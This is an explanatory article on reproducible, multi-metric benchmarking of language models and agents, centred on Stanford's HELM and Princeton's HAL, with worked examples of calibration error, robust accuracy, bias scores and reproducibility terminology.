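# Reproducible multi-metric evaluation of language models and agent systems

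## Why results for different models and agents are hard to compare

Researchers evaluate a language model by running it on tasks whose answers they can check and scoring the results. The scores are used in research papers, purchasing decisions and claims about safety, nearly always to compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. In holistic evaluation, researchers try to make these comparisons sound by testing many models on the same tasks under the same conditions and measuring several properties besides accuracy. The two main examples are HELM, from Stanford, and HAL, from Princeton. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in steps instead of only answering.

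### Models, benchmarks and agents

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates more text, the completion, one fragment at a time and with some randomness. People use this same interface for every task, from summarizing a report to sorting complaints. This makes the models flexible, but it also means that somebody has to write a prompt for every test.

Liang and colleagues give an example from the anatomy part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. The question asks for the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer). Before a model can attempt it, the tester has to settle details that a human examinee would hardly notice. The tester can list all four options under letters in one prompt and ask for a letter, or put each option in its own prompt and compare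 the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The tester can also put a few solved questions before this one, or none. If the answer key has "D" and the model writes "Homeostasis", the tester needs a rule for whether that counts as correct.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a scoring rule. A harness is the software that sends the tasks to a model, collects the completions, scores them and keeps the records. One of the most widely used is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

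An agent adds software around the model. Suppose that the tester gives the model a search engine for the anatomy question. The model only generates text, so it cannot operate the search engine itself. Additional software has to state in the prompt that searching is possible, detect a search request in the completion, run the search, paste the results into the next prompt, and stop the process after a final answer or too many steps. These prompts, tools and control code are the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up the agent. Agents are usually given longer tasks than a vocabulary question, such as repairing a fault in a program or rebooking a flight. Kapoor and colleagues note that one attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

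Suppose one company reports that its model scored 80% on the anatomy questions and a second company reports 75% for its own. The first model may know more anatomy. Or the first company may have put five solved examples in its prompts while the second used none, scored answers more leniently, or given its model a search engine. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone which of these explains the difference. After three years of maintaining the EleutherAI harness, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues published *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The paper lists among the field's persistent problems that models are sensitive to the evaluation setup and that proper comparison is difficult. It adds that part of the cause is social, because much of the knowledge about how to run these tests properly is tacit and held by separate groups that do not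 share it.

### The patchwork before HELM

Liang and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 language models and recorded which datasets each model had been tested on. The literature contained 405 datasets, but different models had been tested on different ones. HELM has 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a use of a language model, such as answering questions or summarizing news, that researchers have turned into a test with a list of inputs and reference answers. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of these scenarios, or just under three of the 16.

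With so few results per model, whether two models share a scenario depends largely on chance. If each model's three scenarios were drawn at random from the sixteen, two models would share about half a scenario on average. Actual overlap was slightly higher because researchers favoured a few scenarios, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. But several core scenarios had no results for any model. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues could find no public results for some other models, including ones from Cohere and Yandex.

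Even the 17.9% figure overstates earlier coverage, because it counts a scenario as covered if anyone had ever run the model on it, in the original paper or later, under any conditions. On HellaSwag, for instance, the published accuracy for T5 came after fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, while the accuracy for OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3, came from prompting alone. The T5 figure therefore measures how well a model learns the task from extra training, and the davinci figure measures how well a model does the task from a prompt. Liang and colleagues are careful not to blame anyone for this. T5 dates from 2019, and prompting with a few solved examples only became popular with GPT-3 the year after.

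Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on its core scenarios, using the same prompting method throughout. This raised the average share of core scenarios on which each model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the missing 4%. Including HELM's more specialized tests, the evaluation took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees for commercial models, and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open models.

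While filling in the table, Liang and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 74.4% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. As far as they knew, this was the best result by any method. The specialized system UnifiedQA-v2 had reached 67.4%. Outsiders could already use the model and download the dataset, but it seems that nobody had tested the model on NarrativeQA and published the result.

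The 96.0% coverage figure describes only the models that the Stanford group could access, and some of the strongest models of 2022 were not among them. Only ten of the 30 models were open. Another 17 were available through company interfaces on the companies' terms, and three were closed, so testing them required the developers' cooperation. Bommasani, Liang and Lee acknowledge in *Language Models are Changing AI* that Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla are absent because the group could not get access to them.

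### The same problem with agents

Comparing thirty models on sixteen scenarios requires 480 results. Comparing agents requires even more, because each combination of model and scenario needs a separate result for each scaffold. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. In HAL's tests, OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting solved 54% of a set of programming tasks in one scaffold and 6% in another.

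Kapoor and colleagues searched earlier work for results on the nine benchmarks and the models they had chosen for HAL. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models with the same scaffold. HAL is the official leaderboard for two of the nine benchmarks, and its survey lists no earlier results for them, so two out of seven may be a fairer figure. Even by that count, most of the benchmarks lacked results for four models in one scaffold, which is about the least anyone would want before ranking models.

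In TAU-bench Airline, one of the benchmarks in the survey, the agent handles customer service for an airline and a second language model plays the customer. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 with an added prompt instruction to make better use of its reasoning. OpenAI tested o4-mini with no custom tools or prompting. The team behind GLM-4.5 published scores for several OpenAI models after optimizing the simulated customer. Differences between these scores can therefore reflect the prompts and simulated customers as well as the models.

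Results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches and reasoning, are hard to compare because there are so many scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone appears in more than twenty differently named scaffolds, many of them leaderboard entries with little or no description. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, most of the earlier results come from models without any scaffold.

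### From collections of datasets to HELM and HAL

Researchers had been widening their tests for years before HELM. In the mid-2010s a typical benchmark was one dataset, such as SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE then bundled a few language-understanding datasets, and EleutherAI's harness in 2021 and BIG-bench in 2022 expanded these bundles into large collections. Liang and colleagues place HELM in this line, but they object that its predecessors were lists of datasets, each with its customary metric, usually accuracy, and that readers can't tell from such a list what is missing. Work on agents has partly separate origins in reinforcement learning, where the Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari games in 2013. HAL combines the two lines, and its authors include Liang, Bommasani and others from the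 HELM team. Neither leaderboard is still adding new models. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, and HAL's project page, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, announces a pause while the team works on measuring reliability.

### The three elements of holistic evaluation

Liang and colleagues define holistic evaluation by three elements, the first of which is broad coverage with an open statement of the gaps. Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, so they list possible uses and desirable properties and show which ones they test and which they don't. Bommasani and colleagues say the gaps in the first version of HELM include all languages other than English, applications such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together. Stating these gaps makes it clear that a good HELM score doesn't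 show that a model also works in Portuguese, for example.

The second element of HELM is measuring several properties at once. It has seven groups of metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Earlier researchers measured some of these, but usually on separate datasets, for example toxicity on prompts written to provoke it. The Stanford group wanted to measure every property on the same scenarios because trade-offs are visible only then. For example, one model may answer questions about stories more accurately than another but do much worse when the questions contain typing errors. Someone choosing between the two needs both results for the same task. The seven groups of metrics and 16 scenarios make 112 combinations, of which the group measured 98.

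The third element, standardization, directly addresses the patchwork. As far as possible, every model gets the same scenarios and the same adaptation, HELM's term for the procedure that makes a general model attempt a particular task. In HELM this meant using the same simple prompts, normally with five solved examples. When the prompts are the same, they can't explain a difference in score.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to giving every model the same prompts, which is that those prompts may suit some models better than others. A model that does badly in HELM's format might do well in another, and more elaborate prompting could have led to qualitatively different findings. They also note differences that no prompt can equalize. Some developers used far more computing power for training than others, and some models may have seen the test questions during training. Standardized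 scores therefore show how models compare under one stated set of conditions, but not how each would do at its best. They still allow a much better comparison than scores from unrelated setups.

Standardizing test conditions also requires agreement on what is being evaluated. HELM explicitly evaluated the language model rather than a system built for one task. The choice is less obvious for agents, because a scaffold that one developer treats as part of the test conditions may be another developer's product.

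### Getting the same result again

Comparing results also requires assuming that each would come out the same if someone produced it again. This can mean several things. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines separate terms for them based on who does the work and whose artifacts (code, data and other digital materials) they use.

| Term | Who gets the result again | With what | Question it answers |
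|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | Its own setup | Is the number stable, or an accident of one run? |
| Reproducibility | An independent team | The first team's artifacts | Do the published materials really give the published number? |
| Replicability | An independent team | Artifacts that it developed entirely by itself | Does the finding hold outside one particular implementation? |

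In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match usage in other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Older papers may therefore use the two terms the other way round.

The company that reports 80% on the anatomy questions has a repeatable result if its own staff run the harness again next week and get 80%. A university group reproduces the result if it downloads the company's prompts and scoring code and also gets 80%. To replicate the result, the group would have to write its own prompts and scoring code and, on a strict reading, collect its own anatomy questions too.

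Each kind of failure suggests a different cause. If a company can repeat its result but outsiders cannot reproduce it, the company probably left a setting out of its report. If outsiders can reproduce the result but not replicate it, the 80% probably depends partly on one particular prompt or scoring rule. Even a reproducible score can be wrong. If the answer key wrongly listed catabolism as the correct option, every team that used the key would reproduce the same wrong score.

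Reproducing a result does not require identical numbers. An earlier version of the rules, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), calls for agreement within a tolerance acceptable for the kind of experiment, and adds that the differences should not change a paper's main claims. For a leaderboard, the second condition can be harder to meet. A drift of one percentage point hardly matters to the claim that a model answers about 80% of anatomy questions, but it is enough to overturn the claim that the model beats a rival at 79.5%.

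## Scenarios and the choice of what to test

Even a reproducible score is of little use to a reader who wants the model for a use the benchmark does not test. A hospital that needs summaries of patient records learns little from a model's score on anatomy questions. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which uses of a model to test. HELM calls these uses scenarios.

### What a scenario consists of

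Liang and colleagues describe a scenario by its task, domain and language. The task is what the model has to do, such as answering questions or detecting abusive comments. The domain is the kind of text, defined by its genre, who wrote it or whom it concerns, and the period it dates from. Their examples include answering questions about present-day English clinical notes written by doctors, and detecting toxicity in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

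A scenario needs a list of instances as well as a description, because a description alone can't be run as a test. Each instance has an input and one or more references, which are possible answers with labels such as "correct". In the anatomy example, the task is question answering, the domain is anatomy exams and the language is English. The input is the question about the body's normal state, and the references are the four options, of which only homeostasis is labeled "correct". Some instances are solved examples in the prompts, and the others are used for scoring.

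References can also be web passages ranked by relevance, as for the search query "how much does a spectacled bear weigh", or a summary written by a person, as for a news article. A scenario does not include the wording of the prompt, so testers can put the same anatomy question to a model in several formats.

### Choosing from the top down

Earlier benchmarks collected existing datasets. HELM tried to reverse this approach by first describing the space of possible scenarios, then choosing some of them for coverage, value and feasibility, and finally listing what it had left out.

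To choose the tasks, the designers listed the standard ones in each subject area of a major 2022 conference on language processing, from translation to grammar correction. They dropped translation because they were testing models only in English, and sentence parsing because users rarely encounter it directly. This left question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. They added a sixth task, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many smaller sorting jobs for which people use language models.

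Ideally, Liang and colleagues would have tested every task in every domain, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Just six tasks, ten kinds of text, five groups of writers and three periods would make 900 scenarios in a single language. The researchers instead aimed to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. In the 900-scenario example, sixteen well-chosen scenarios could include every task, kind of text, group and period at least once, but they would miss 98% of the combinations. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Separate coverage could easily miss, for example, that a model detects toxic comments well in general but badly in text by members of a marginalized group.

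Starting with a list lets readers check for omissions. Someone who wonders about translation can see that the designers considered it and why they left it out.

In practice, though, HELM's method overlaps with collecting existing datasets. The designers could not draw up a full list of domains, so they looked for variety while picking datasets. For sentiment analysis, they had engineering time for only one dataset, and they chose the IMDB film reviews because they came with a set of altered reviews needed to measure robustness. For some domains, such as text by elderly people, they found few datasets or none. A top-down list can expose such gaps, but filling them requires new tests.

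### Core and targeted scenarios

The result was 16 core scenarios, and more than half of them are question answering.

| Task | Core scenarios | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Search queries with and without a source passage, stories, conversations, everyday situations, elementary science, common misconceptions, academic subjects, yes/no questions |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Web passages to rank by how well they answer a query |
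| Summarization | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Readers' comments on news sites |
| Miscellaneous text classification | 1 | Eleven practical sorting jobs, such as assigning bank customers' questions to 77 categories |

These scenarios are called "core" because the designers applied the full range of metrics to them as far as they could, not because they thought them more fundamental than the rest. HELM has 26 further scenarios in seven targeted evaluations, each of which isolates one skill or risk: linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, memorization of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxic output. Of these scenarios, 21 were new or had not featured in mainstream evaluations of language models.

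Liang and colleagues' targeted evaluations changed at least one conclusion. The models rarely produced toxic text on the core scenarios, but all of them produced it much more readily when given prompts that were themselves toxic. A reader with only the core results might have concluded that toxic output was hardly a problem.

All 42 scenarios are in English. They cover African American English and the English of several countries, but mainly by measuring how well models predict such text. The model that predicted tweets best, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, needed 1.506 bits per byte for tweets in White English and 2.114 for tweets in African American English (lower is better). This gap doesn't show how much worse the model would be at a task such as answering a question in African American English.

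### How the selection changed as models improved

A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) described the original benchmark as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller one. Computing time was a problem for broad benchmarks generally. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that testing one model could take thousands of hours of processor time.

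HELM Lite uses nine datasets. Four come from HELM's old core, and two sets of mathematics problems come from its targeted evaluations. The other three are new and cover medical licensing exams, legal interpretation and translation into English, subjects that HELM had treated thinly or not at all. Liang and colleagues explain that simplifying the benchmark made room for these additions.

Of the six original tasks, only question answering clearly survived in HELM Lite. HELM Lite dropped information retrieval because it was very expensive to run, since the model has to judge many passages for every query. The HELM Lite announcement gives no specific reason for dropping summarization, sentiment analysis or toxicity detection. There was a good case for removing summarization at least, because the automatic scores in 2022 had largely failed to separate better summaries from worse ones. Safety moved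 to a separate benchmark, which the Stanford group was developing with MLCommons, an industry consortium. HELM Lite measures only capabilities, and its designers list safety, instruction following, dialogue, and images and other media as gaps.

Two of those gaps closed in HELM Capabilities, which Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, released in March 2025. It has five scenarios, one for each of five abilities:

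- general knowledge (MMLU-Pro, an extension of MMLU)
- reasoning (GPQA, graduate-level science questions)
- instruction following (IFEval)
- dialogue (WildBench)
- mathematics (Omni-MATH, problems of olympiad difficulty)

An IFEval prompt might ask for a summary of more than 300 words without a single comma, which a program can check.

The designers chose each dataset based on its quality, how recent it was and whether it was saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguished between them. A scenario could therefore be replaced because models had improved, even if people still used them for the same task. All five datasets dated from November 2023 or later, and the designers had dropped the separate tests of law, medicine and translation. Stanford also changed the rule for ranking models.

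In 2022, HELM's designers started from uses of a model, such as summarizing the news. For HELM Capabilities in 2025, they started from five abilities instead, and did not derive them from a wider taxonomy. This makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but it's a step back by HELM's own definition of holistic evaluation, which requires stating openly what is missing.

Much of the breadth moved into specialized leaderboards. By 2025 Stanford CRFM had separate ones for safety, instruction following, and Chinese and Thai. Its software page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, also lists medicine and finance and links to a paper on MedHELM, a version of HELM for medical tasks. Finding out whether a model is both capable and safe now means combining results from several leaderboards, which may not cover the same models.

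Two later leaderboards show how such extensions come about. HELM Long Context, from September 2025, tests models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. Stanford CRFM built it because developers' own results were not comparable. Google, for instance, had used an internal version of one test that was unavailable to outsiders. HELM Arabic, from December 2025, combines seven existing benchmarks, including school exams from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf, a test of Arabic grammar, a set of safety questions specific to the region, and a human translation of MMLU. Its stated purpose is to better understand models' multilingual abilities.

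### Does a taxonomy make an evaluation holistic?

One objection to HELM's taxonomy is that its list of tasks came from a research conference, so it reflects what researchers were studying in 2022. Liang and colleagues concede that these are not necessarily the tasks with the greatest social or economic impact, and that companies were already selling applications that researchers had hardly studied. They also acknowledge mistakes, such as overlooking the task of turning data into text when they decided which tasks were user-facing.

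They raise a broader version of the objection themselves. Influential benchmarks often come from wealthy and powerful institutions such as Stanford, so a small group's priorities steer a whole field's work. They respond by explaining their choices, publishing the code and the models' outputs, and inviting others to contribute scenarios. Outsiders can then challenge the selection, but they still don't have an equal say in it, because building and running a large benchmark takes money and access to models.

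An evaluation's partners may also influence the choice of tests. Stanford CRFM produced HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model ranked first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. This doesn't prove bias, and the benchmarks already existed and anyone can inspect the prompts and responses. But having a partner whose own model is being evaluated is a good reason to check how the organizers chose the tests.

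A second objection is that no finite set of scenarios can represent an open-ended space of uses. Nobody can count the possible uses of a language model, so the share that sixteen scenarios cover is unknown. Liang and colleagues accept this and add that some tasks only become conceivable once the technology for them exists. They also didn't choose their scenarios at random, so there is no statistical basis for extending an average over them to all uses.

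A small selection might still be enough to rank models. Stanford CRFM compared the model rankings from HELM Long Context and HELM Capabilities, which share no scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the comparison covered only about ten models, all of which the testers had picked for doing well on HELM Capabilities.

Scores carry over much less well from one test to another. In the long-context tests, GPT-4.1 answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly, but it scored 0.214 out of 1 when it had to find and copy a particular text, such as the sixth riddle about cars, from a long conversation. The scales differ, since the second measures how closely the copy matches the original, but a reader who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated how well the model handles long inputs.

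The top-ranked model overall can also be a poor choice for a particular use. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall on HELM's core scenarios. But on one of the eleven classification tasks, screening papers for a systematic review, it scored 40.8% while several other models reached 97.5%. Liang and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to first identify the scenarios closest to their own use and give those priority.

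For uses with no close scenario, HELM offers only its list of gaps. The list includes medical, financial, educational and customer-service text, historical documents, and any breakdown by writers' age or social class. It also includes non-native speakers of English and groups that matter outside the United States, such as castes in India. Even a careful list can be wrong. Liang and colleagues write that their benchmark doesn't cover customer service or biomedical text, yet its classification tasks include bank customers' questions and the detection of adverse drug effects.

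Medicine, finance and several languages later got their own leaderboards. Naming these gaps may have helped, but it's hard to say how much. Outside interest clearly played a part, as with Arabic.AI and with LVMH, the luxury-goods company that partnered with Stanford on the long-context tests. No leaderboard mentioned here is devoted to older writers, non-native speakers or castes, and there may be less commercial demand for such tests. HELM is now in maintenance mode, so other groups will probably have to fill the remaining gaps.

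A warning about gaps in a benchmark also helps only the people who read it. HELM's account of what is missing starts on page 77 of the paper, and many people who use a leaderboard look only at the ranking. Clinical notes, which Liang and colleagues used to illustrate what a scenario is, were among the gaps in 2022. A hospital that read the account would have learned that it needed to run its own tests, but not how any of the 30 models would do on them.

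## Metrics beyond accuracy

A hospital that runs its own tests also has to decide what to measure. It will want to know how many of a model's summaries are correct, whether typing errors in the records cause mistakes, and whether the summaries are worse for some groups of patients. HELM addresses the same question of what to measure for language models in general.

Liang and colleagues collected 32 desirable properties from the subject lists of AI conferences, including accuracy, privacy, creativity and emotional intelligence. They kept the ones that an outsider can measure by sending prompts to a model and examining the completions and their probabilities. This excluded interpretability, which requires access to the model's internals, and privacy, which in their view requires knowing how the developer built the model. The seven that remained, from accuracy to efficiency, are the properties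 HELM measures. HELM's list reflects what testers could measure on all 30 models, so a property's absence doesn't mean the designers thought it unimportant.

### Every metric on the same scenario

HELM's main design choice was to measure all seven properties on each core scenario instead of on separate datasets. In an illustrative example from Liang and colleagues, a model's accuracy on anatomy questions is 57.1% with the original wording, 55.1% when the questions contain small flaws such as misspellings, and 52.4% when testers change the dialect or the people mentioned. All three figures come from the same questions, so the drops can't be due to one dataset being harder than another.

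HELM measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and property. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model picks an option rather than writing text. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization scenarios. One reason for these omissions is that the researchers doubted they could alter a news article and still know what a good summary of it should contain.

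A reported score can still provide little information. For example, HELM measures toxicity when models classify film reviews, but the model only has to write a label such as "positive", so its output is unlikely to be toxic.

The design also restricts the choice of metrics, because a metric has to work on nearly every scenario. Few datasets record who wrote a text, so HELM mostly measures fairness by altering the text instead of comparing real groups of writers. Liang and colleagues accept possibly less precise measurements in exchange for much wider coverage.

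### Accuracy

In HELM, accuracy is an umbrella term for each scenario's customary measure of correctness. For classification this is exact match, the share of outputs that are identical to the correct label. For search it includes the mean reciprocal rank: a query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the model's list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Many free-form answers get an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer:

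F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, also counts overlap with a reference text.

Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness. Suppose the reference answer is "the council approved the budget". The answer "the council rejected the budget" has four of the five words right and gets an F1 of 80%, although it means the opposite. "Councillors voted for the spending plan" is correct but shares only one "the" with the reference, so its F1 is 18%.

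All these scores are also averages over the test instances. As Liang and colleagues point out, a high average can hide poor results for a minority.

### Calibration

If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into groups of equal size, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

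ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct in group − average confidence in group|

Here are ten invented answers in two groups.

| Group | Confidence | Correct? | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 95%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 85% | yes, yes, yes, no, yes | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Less confident half | 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% | yes, no, no, yes, no | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

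Each group contains half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. On average, the model's confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

The result depends on the grouping. If the tester puts each of the ten answers in its own group, the error rises to 0.376, because a single answer can only be 0% or 100% correct. HELM uses ten groups, so it needs far more than ten answers for a meaningful figure.

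A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore also measure selective classification, the accuracy on only the questions where the model is most confident. For example, a model that answers ten questions might get 60% right overall, 80% of the more confident half, and 100% of the most confident tenth, which is a single answer. HELM reports accuracy on the most confident tenth and the average over all possible cut-offs.

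Calibration error can change while selective accuracy stays the same. If the model in the example halved all its confidence values, their order would not change and neither would the selective accuracy, but the calibration error would rise to 0.225. The correct order is enough for someone who only wants to pass the most doubtful cases to a human, but someone who wants to act on a stated 90% needs the values themselves to be accurate.

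### Robustness

Robustness in HELM is mainly the ability to give the right answer despite small changes that leave the meaning intact, such as lower-case letters or common misspellings. The tester makes several versions of each input and counts only the worst result:

robust accuracy = average over inputs of (lowest score on any version of the input)

For three invented questions, this could look as follows.

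| Question | Original | Lower case | Misspelling | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The worst-case accuracy of 33% is lower than the accuracy on any single kind of version because lower case and misspellings cause errors on different questions. Worst-case accuracy also tends to fall as testers add more versions, so robustness scores from benchmarks with different sets of changes are not comparable.

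HELM makes the same mild changes to the input for every model. The results don't show how well a model handles kinds of text that were rare in its training data, or an attacker who keeps searching for wording that makes it fail. Testing against such an attacker would take many more queries.

Stability is a fault when an edit to the input changes the correct answer. A model that labels every film review positive will give the same answer after a misspelling, but also after "gripping" is changed to "boring". For two scenarios, film reviews and yes/no questions, HELM therefore uses contrast sets, in which the datasets' authors made small edits that change the correct answer. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, was among the most accurate on the film reviews, but its accuracy dropped by more than 8% on the contrast sets.

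Such tests are still in use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes one, AA-Symmetry, in an index of how well models make decisions. The test checks whether a model stays consistent when the tester reorders or rewords the options or negates the question.

### Fairness

HELM measures fairness in two ways. In counterfactual tests, the tester changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Some changes suggest a different writer, such as replacing words of standard American English with African American English. Others alter the people in the text, such as changing "he" to "she". For each example, the score is the model's worst result across the versions. HELM also reports performance disparities, which are differences in accuracy between groups, such as between comments that mention Black people and comments that mention White people.

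Counterfactual tests work on almost any text, but they only swap some words in one group's writing. Groups may also differ in topic and sentence structure, which a word swap doesn't capture. Measuring performance disparities between groups does capture these differences, but it requires group labels, which most datasets lack.

### Bias and toxicity

In HELM, fairness concerns how accurate a model is for different groups, and bias concerns what it writes about them. Liang and colleagues adopt a definition of bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" and measure it by counting words. In one of their examples, a model's completions contain five male terms and two female ones. The bias is the average distance from an even split:

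½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214

The score is 0 if both groups appear equally often and 0.5 if only one appears. A second score uses only the terms that occur together with a particular word, such as "mathematician". It detects stereotypes that the overall score does not. If a model writes about equal numbers of doctors and nurses, and the doctors are always male and the nurses always female, its overall score is 0, but its score for each profession is 0.5.

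An even split isn't always the right standard. A correct summary of an article about a women's football match will contain more female terms than male ones, and the metric will count this as bias. The counts also depend on the word lists and miss subtler signs of bias, such as specifying "male nurse" but never "female nurse".

HELM measures toxicity as the share of completions that a separate classifier, the Perspective API, labels as toxic. Liang and colleagues chose it over newer classifiers because other researchers had already studied its weaknesses in depth. One of their own examples may show such a weakness. The prompt says that the politician Caspar Weinberger's father was "the younger", the model continues with "son of an immigrant grocer", and the classifier labels the completion toxic. Toxicity also depends on the context and on who is judging, and a single classifier can't represent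 either.

### Efficiency

Efficiency covers the cost of training a model and the cost of using it. For training, HELM takes the developer's figures for energy and emissions, or estimates them:

energy = number of processors × average power of each × training time × data-center overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

HELM multiplies the processors' energy use by 1.1 to account for overhead, mostly cooling. For 1,000 processors drawing 0.3 kilowatts each for 1,000 hours, the estimate would be 330,000 kilowatt-hours. Some developers, including AI21 Labs, had not published enough details about their models for a reliable estimate.

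The time a model takes to answer a request reflects its efficiency in use, but also the company's hardware and how many other users are waiting. Liang and colleagues therefore calculated two runtimes. The denoised runtime keeps the company's own hardware and software but removes the fluctuations from waiting and congestion. The idealized runtime estimates how long each model would take on the same optimized hardware and software, which makes it the fairer comparison, but it requires knowing the model's architecture. Both runtimes add the time for reading the prompt, which depends on its length, to a constant time for each output token. For agents, which may call a model many times in one task, testers more often count tokens and dollars.

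### What the extra metrics showed in 2022

The most accurate models also tended to be the most robust and the fairest. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three measures, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was in the top three on each. There were large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, the questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its worst-case score under small changes to the text was 38.9%.

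Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. The relationship also changed with how the testers posed the questions. Calibration was therefore worth measuring separately, since nobody could have inferred it from accuracy.

The 30 models showed no strong overall trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Within one developer's family of models, larger versions were more accurate but less efficient. However, a large model from one developer could be less accurate than a small one from another.

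The columns for bias and toxicity were much less informative, because levels were low on average and similar across models. HELM's targeted evaluations revealed more. One of them, BBQ, consists of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Only three models exceeded 40% accuracy: text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). They were also the only models whose errors on the ambiguous questions leaned toward common social prejudices. Measuring everything on the same scenario thus worked well for calibration and robustness, but bias and toxicity needed tests designed to elicit them.

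Summarization exposed a problem with accuracy itself. The automatic scores unsurprisingly failed to separate better summaries from worse ones, because they rely on overlap with a reference, as in the council budget example.

### Do robustness and fairness add anything?

If robustness and fairness correlate so strongly with accuracy, testers could perhaps skip measuring them. This would save money, because each altered version of a question requires another paid query.

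Part of the correlation follows from how worst-case accuracy is defined. An input counts as a success only if the model gets the original and all the altered versions right, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Models that are bad at a task will do badly on all three measures. For a rough ranking of 30 models ranging from weak to strong, accuracy alone would probably have been enough.

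But someone choosing a model will usually look only at the strongest few, and a general correlation is little help there. A buyer who picked TNLG v2 for its accuracy on questions about stories would have got a model that could lose almost half its score to small changes in the text. The size of this drop is more informative than the worst-case score because it overlaps much less with accuracy. A benchmark on a tight budget could measure the drop for the leading models only.

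The objection that one number can't represent a contested notion such as fairness is harder to answer. Liang and colleagues themselves describe fairness as a contested social construct that researchers can measure in many ways, and their results show that the choice of measure can change whether a model looks fair. In a test of detecting toxic comments, Meta's OPT model was right on 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people. By this measure it treated the groups alike, although it was barely better than chance for either. When the comments were slightly altered, its worst-case accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments mentioning Black people and 24.3% for those mentioning White people.

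Some fairness questions aren't about accuracy. Liang and colleagues ask whether a model should answer speakers of African American English in their own dialect, but they leave the question open, and no test score can settle it.

The numbers are still useful. A large drop in accuracy when "he" becomes "she" is a defect on almost any view of fairness, but a small drop doesn't prove that a model is fair. A label such as "accuracy after swapping gendered words" would mislead fewer readers than "fairness", though it is clumsier.

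### Knowing when not to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, 2025), a more recent benchmark, shows how a second metric can change the order of the leading models. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no access to a search engine and may decline to answer.

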